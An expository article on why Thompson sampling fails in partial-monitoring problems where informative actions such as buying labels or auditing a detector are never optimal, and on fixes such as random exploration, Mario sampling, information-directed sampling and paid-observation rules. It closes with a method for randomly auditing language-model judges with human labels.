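Thompson sampling checks its detector only if checking is the best action under some hypothesis in the prior. If a check is useful only for the information it provides, Thompson sampling never checks, and its regret can grow in proportion to the number of cases. The simplest fix is to check a few cases at random. Other fixes have lower regret, but they need more calculation or apply to fewer problems.

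### Actions that hide their own losses

In partial monitoring, the decision-maker knows in advance the loss and the signal each action would produce in every possible situation. The signal need not reveal the loss. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which the signal is the reward. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives the example of a seller who can taste each apple before selling it. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten, but nobody will buy it afterwards. If the seller doesn't taste it, a customer may get a rotten apple, and the seller never finds out.

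Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, use a spam filter to show how Thompson sampling can fail. For each email, the user has three options:

| Action | Loss if the email is genuine | Loss if it is spam | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as spam | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Treat it as genuine | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Buy the true label | c | c | The label |

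Suppose the user thinks that either all the emails are spam or none are, with even odds. The best action is to treat every email as spam in the first case and as genuine in the second. Buying a label is best in neither case, because it always costs c, so Thompson sampling never buys one. The other two actions give the user no information, so the odds stay even and the user in effect flips a coin for every email.

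The expected loss over 1,000 emails is 500. If a label costs 0.2, a user who buys one at the start loses 0.2 in total. Thompson sampling fails this way at any label price above zero.

Russo and colleagues describe a milder case. One of 100 actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. A further action gives at most a half but reveals which of the 100 is the good one. Thompson sampling never takes the revealing action because that action can't be the best. It tries the others one by one and fails about 50 times on average before it finds the good one. It can at least learn from each failure, unlike the user of the spam filter.

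### A camera that may be reversed

The same thing can happen with a detector. After a flood, a rescue team must decide whether anyone is inside each of 1,000 houses, half of which are occupied. A thermal camera reports "person" or "nothing" for each house and is equally accurate for occupied and empty houses. Its accuracy is 0.9 if the software is set up properly and 0.1 if somebody has swapped the labels, and the team considers the two equally likely. Each wrong decision incurs a loss of 1. The team can also audit a house by sending someone to look, which always gives the right answer but incurs a loss of 0.2.

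The expected loss per house is:

| Action | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the report | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reverse the report | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Audit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This is the spam problem again, with "the report is right" and "the report is wrong" in place of genuine email and spam. Auditing isn't the best action in either case, so a team that uses Thompson sampling never audits. It trusts half of the reports, reverses the other half, and never learns which choices were right.

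The expected loss is 500 over the 1,000 houses, compared with 100 for a team that knows the accuracy. A team that audits the first five houses, then trusts the camera if it was right at least three times and reverses its readings otherwise, loses about 107, including 1 for the audits. It has less than a 1 per cent chance of drawing the wrong conclusion about the camera.

The team can't tell from the reports alone whether its camera is working or reversed, because half of the houses are occupied and so either kind of camera reports "person" half the time. If the team knew that only one house in ten was occupied, it would need no audits. A working camera would report "person" for 18 per cent of houses and a reversed one for 82 per cent, so a few dozen reports would be enough to tell which kind it had.

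### What the prior has to contain

Now suppose the team also considers it possible that the camera is broken and guesses at random, with an accuracy of 0.5. In that case, trusting and reversing both lose 0.5 per house, so auditing, which loses 0.2, is the best action. If the three accuracies are equally likely at the start, the team audits a third of the first houses, and each audit gives evidence about all three.

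Suppose the camera is working. If the first audit finds it right, the chance of auditing the next house is still one third, because the result is exactly as strong as evidence against a reversed camera as it is for a working one. The chance falls to 15 per cent after three audits that all find the camera right, and to 5 per cent after five. On average the team wrongly reverses fewer than two reports in the whole search.

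The number of audits grows as ln T / D(0.9, 0.5), the same kind of formula as the Lai–Robbins limit. The divergence is 0.368, which gives about 19 audits for 1,000 houses. Each audit adds 0.1 to the expected loss compared with trusting the camera, and the total expected loss is about 103. If the camera instead guesses at random, the team audits nearly every house, which is the best it can do.

The team learns about reversed labels only because it suspects a different fault, a broken camera. If that suspicion is weak, the first audit comes late. With a prior probability of only 1 per cent that the camera is broken, the team waits 100 houses on average before the first audit and loses about 60 more houses than a team that knows the camera works.

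If the prior makes every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, the team audits about 60 per cent of houses at first, because auditing is the best action at any accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8. Similarly, USS-TS, the rule for choosing among tests in order of cost, keeps buying later tests because its uniform priors always leave some chance that they are worth the money.

So Thompson sampling will take the informative action only if its prior includes a hypothesis under which that action is best, even ignoring the information it provides. Sometimes no such hypothesis exists. If an audit cost 0.6 instead of 0.2, it would never be the best action, because either trusting or reversing the camera's reports loses at most 0.5 per house, whatever the camera's accuracy. No prior could then make Thompson sampling audit, even though auditing five houses would cut the expected loss from 500 to about 109.

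### Four classes of problem

Researchers have sorted partial monitoring problems with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes, according to how fast the regret of the best possible rule grows in the worst case. Lattimore and Szepesvári state the result, which several groups had assembled piece by piece:

| Class | Growth over n rounds | For a million rounds, before constants | Example |
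|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | Spam filter with free labels |
| Easy | √n | 1,000 | Ordinary bandits, spam filter with labels that cost less than 0.5 |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | Spam filter with labels that cost more than 0.5 |
| Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 | Spam filter with no labels for sale |

Easy and hard problems differ in how much regret it takes to get information when the decision is close. Suppose that audits cost 0.6 and that the camera's accuracy differs from 0.5 by a small amount δ. The team needs on the order of 1/δ² audits to learn whether to trust or reverse the reports, and each audit adds a fixed amount to the regret. Without them, the team loses on the order of δ × n. The two losses are equal when δ is about n^(−1/3), and both are then about n^(2/3).

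In an ordinary bandit, a trial of the worse arm loses only the gap δ, so the worst-case regret grows only as √n. The camera problem is similar when each audit has a loss of 0.2, because the close decisions are those with an accuracy near 0.2 or 0.8, where an audit loses almost the same as acting on the report.

Thompson sampling can fail in both of the middle classes. In the original example, the spam filter is an easy problem when requesting a label adds little loss, but Thompson sampling's regret still grows in proportion to the number of emails.

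### Exploring at random

The most direct fix is to take a random action occasionally. If the rescue team audits 5 per cent of houses at random and uses Thompson sampling for the rest, with only the two original hypotheses, its expected loss falls from 500 to about 119, which is 19 points above the minimum. About 5 of those points come from the audits themselves, and the rest come from wrong decisions made before the team has learned from the audits which hypothesis is true.

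Lattimore and Szepesvári proved a regret bound for a rule of this type. With a small probability γ the decision-maker picks one of the k actions at random, and otherwise follows Thompson sampling. Random actions add at most γ × n to the regret, and imperfect knowledge adds an amount proportional to √(n/γ), because a rule that explores less learns more slowly. The best γ shrinks as n^(−1/3) and makes both parts of order n^(2/3), the slowest possible growth for a hard problem.

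The guarantee holds for any prior, on average over that prior. For the camera, the guarantee works out at about 32,000 over a million houses, with random actions taken about 1 per cent of the time. Thompson sampling without the repair would lose 400,000 more than a team that knew the camera's accuracy.

Random exploration doesn't take advantage of easy problems. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) notes that two earlier methods built on forced exploration have regret guarantees of order n^(2/3) even where √n is possible.

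### Moving probability towards the useful actions

Lattimore and Szepesvári adapted Thompson sampling for most easy problems. Their rule, Mario sampling, starts with the usual probabilities, then shifts some of the probability from actions that look bad to better-looking actions that lie between the bad ones and the current favourite.

In the camera problem, auditing lies between trusting and reversing because it is the best action at intermediate accuracies. The rule can therefore give auditing some probability even if no hypothesis in the prior has such an accuracy. At the start, Thompson sampling trusts or reverses with probability one half each. Auditing is the favourite because its expected loss is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two actions, so the rule gives all three actions probability one third.

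Suppose the first audit shows that the camera was right. Thompson sampling would then trust the report with probability 0.9 and reverse it with probability 0.1. Trusting is now the favourite, with an expected loss of 0.18, and the path from reversing to trusting goes through auditing. The rule splits the 0.1 evenly between auditing and reversing, so the team audits 5 per cent of houses and reverses the reports on another 5 per cent. As long as doubt remains after that, the team audits as often as it acts against its best guess.

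Moving probability in this way never raises the expected loss in the current round. It also never cuts an action's probability to less than 1/k of what Thompson sampling would give it, so the rule still learns from all the plausible actions. These two facts keep the information ratio under control, and the regret for any prior is at most

k^(3/2) × (d + 1) × √(8 × n × ln k),

where d is the number of possible outcomes. The camera problem has three actions and two outcomes, which gives about 46 × √n. That is 46,000 for a million houses, more than the bound for random exploration, and the new bound becomes the lower one only after about nine million. Both are limits from a proof, and the actual losses can be much smaller. The bound also applies only to averages over the prior. Lattimore and Szepesvári expect a guarantee for each fixed situation to be provable but leave it open.

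### Weighing loss against information

*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) introduced information-directed sampling, which addresses the problem directly by putting a value on what an action reveals. In each round, the decision-maker chooses the action probabilities that minimise the information ratio, which is the squared expected regret divided by the expected information about which action is best. The decision-maker therefore can't keep choosing an action that reveals nothing while real doubt remains.

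Trusting the camera and reversing it provide no information, so the ratio is infinite unless the team sometimes audits. At the start, an audit has an expected regret of 0.1 and a guess has an expected regret of 0.4, and the team always audits. After one audit that finds the camera right, trusting it has an expected regret of 0.08, and under the rule the team still audits. After two such audits, that regret is about 0.01, and the team audits 11 per cent of the time. After three, the team audits about 1 per cent of the time. The expected loss over 1,000 houses is about 101.

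Kirschner and colleagues proved that a single version of this rule achieves nearly the best possible worst-case growth in all four classes. They assume that rewards and signals both depend linearly on the unknown quantities, which covers every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes. They point out that neither Thompson sampling nor confidence-bound rules can do this. However, the rule requires the decision-maker to estimate the regret and the information for every action in each round.

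### When to stop paying

A fixed budget for audits doesn't settle how many to buy. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this question for bandits in which the player sees the chosen arm's reward only after paying a fee. Paying always earns less on that play than choosing the same arm without paying, so Thompson sampling can't be used to decide when to pay.

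They argue that the best plan is to pay for a while and then stop for good. A player who doesn't pay learns nothing that round and has fewer rounds left to use any information, so if paying isn't worth it in one round, it can't be worth it in the next.

Stopping as soon as one more observation would not be worth making by itself usually means stopping too early. Suppose the rescue team's first audit finds the camera right, which makes it 90 per cent likely that the camera works. If a second audit also finds it right, the team will trust the camera, as it would have done anyway. If the second audit finds it wrong, the camera is as likely to work as not, and trusting it is no worse than reversing its reports. The second audit therefore can't improve the team's decision by itself. But a team that stops there loses about 180 over the 1,000 houses, because it has a 10 per cent chance of being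 wrong about the camera for the rest of the search.

Krueger and colleagues therefore look further ahead. Their rule estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change the player's mind, and multiplies this number by the fee. The player pays if the result is less than the expected loss from committing to the current favourite, times a constant the player chooses.

With that constant set to 1, the rescue team would stop once one kind of audit result leads the other by four. With a lead of three, committing would risk an expected loss of about 1.1, while the three contrary results needed to bring the odds back to even would add 0.6 to the loss. With a lead of four, committing would risk 0.12, and the four contrary results needed would add 0.8. The team needs five audits on average, and its expected loss is about 100.6, the lowest of any rule that stops at a fixed lead.

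In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with fees of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it did well at both fees. Methods that ignored the fee sometimes did badly. Problems of this type are technically classed as "hard", which means no rule can guarantee regret of lower order than n^(2/3) over n rounds.

The same growth appears if the player may pay to see the reward of any arm, including those not played. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) handles this case with a rate of forced observation, which plays the same role as random exploration above. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the setting to rewards that depend on features the player sees before choosing.

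### When Thompson sampling does work

Thompson sampling can do well without seeing the loss of the action it chooses, as long as the actions it takes are informative about the others. Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse a game in which the player sees the losses of all the actions except the one chosen. Thompson sampling's average regret in this game is at most √(2 × n × ln k), or about 215 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

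Tsuchiya, Honda and Sugiyama (2020), in *Analysis and Design of Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, proved the first regret bound for Thompson sampling in partial monitoring. The regret grows only logarithmically under these conditions:

- For any two actions, the signals from those two alone are enough to estimate the difference between their losses.
- One action is strictly better than all the others.
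- The signals depend linearly on the unknown quantities, with normally distributed noise.
- The prior is a normal distribution, which rules nothing out.
- The decision-maker takes every action at least once before sampling begins.

This doesn't contradict the spam example, which breaks the first condition. Neither treating an email as spam nor treating it as genuine produces a signal, so those two actions can't be compared without buying labels. The problem still counts as easy, because that class requires comparisons only between actions that can be tied for best. When labels are cheap, those two are never tied for best, since buying the label is better whenever they are equally good.

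The prior also differs. The two hypotheses in the spam example rule out every situation in which buying a label is the best action, which a normal distribution can't do.

Taking every action once would fix the spam example, where a single label resolves all the uncertainty, but it isn't enough for the camera. After one audit, a team with only the two hypotheses never audits again. It loses about 244 on average over 1,000 houses, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of houses.

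Tsuchiya and colleagues note that their proof needs only that the signals allow a comparison between the best action and each of the others, which is weaker than the first condition. In the camera problem, this weaker condition holds at accuracies between 0.2 and 0.8, where auditing is the best action and reveals everything. It fails at an accuracy of 0.9, because the team would have to compare trusting with reversing.

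They tested their algorithm on a seller who sets a price and learns only whether the customer buys. In the easy version, the seller earns the price after a sale and loses 2 otherwise, so the signal reveals the loss. In the hard version, the loss after a sale is the extra amount the customer would have paid, which the seller never sees. In both versions, with three, five or seven prices and 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling with exact posterior draws had the lowest average regret over 100 runs of the methods tested. Each run began with 20 trials of every price.

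These results come with no guarantee for hard problems. Tsuchiya and colleagues believe that the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that regret grows more slowly in some cases. Their experiment may be one of those cases, but the camera with audits at 0.6 is not, because the rule never audits there.

### Random audits of language-model judges

People who use language models as judges face the same choice, between cheap model scores and expensive human labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for estimating an average human judgement, such as the share of headlines that people would call misinformation. The models score every item, and a person labels a random selection. The method doesn't use Thompson sampling, and it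 is designed to give a reliable estimate rather than to minimise total loss.

The method gives every item a known chance of an audit, never below a fixed minimum. An audited label counts for more if its chance of being audited was small. In the basic version, each item contributes the models' prediction plus a correction, which is zero for an unaudited item and otherwise equals

(human label − prediction) / (chance of an audit).

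Suppose the prediction is 0.9, the true human label is 0 and the chance of an audit is 0.2. Without an audit, the item contributes 0.9 to the estimate. With one, it contributes 0.9 − 0.9/0.2 = −3.6. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 3.6 = 0, which is the human label. The same happens for any prediction, so the estimate is right on average even if the judges are biased or share the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues proved this without assuming anything about the judges' accuracy. More accurate judges only reduce the number of audits needed.

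This works only if every item has some chance of an audit, and under Thompson sampling that chance can be zero. No weighting could then correct the estimate, because items that are never audited have no labels to weight. Random audits at a fixed minimum rate avoid this problem, but they keep adding to the loss. For the rescue team, auditing 1 per cent of a million houses would add about 1,000 if the camera works.

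Above the minimum, Gao and colleagues allocate audits in proportion to the standard deviation of human labels among items with similar scores. The standard deviation is 0.5 where people would apply a label to half of the items and 0.3 where they would apply it to nine in ten, so the first group gets five audits for every three in the second. The method estimates these standard deviations from earlier audits. In a simulation with three judges, it needed about 10 per cent fewer labels than random auditing. Auditing the items on which the judges were least certain saved almost no labels, and auditing those on which they disagreed was clearly worse than choosing at random.

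In another simulation, all three judges misread the same 8 per cent of items. A calculation based on how often they agree would go wrong here, but in more than 95 per cent of runs, the 95 per cent intervals from random audits contained the true average at every point in the stream. The intervals are designed to stay valid however often the user looks at them, so the user can stop auditing as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

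Gao and colleagues also measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. The true rate in their data was about 62 per cent. Their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

The guarantee assumes that the items keep coming from the same population and that the human labels contain no errors. If the auditors make mistakes, the interval is for the average of their labels, including the wrong ones.
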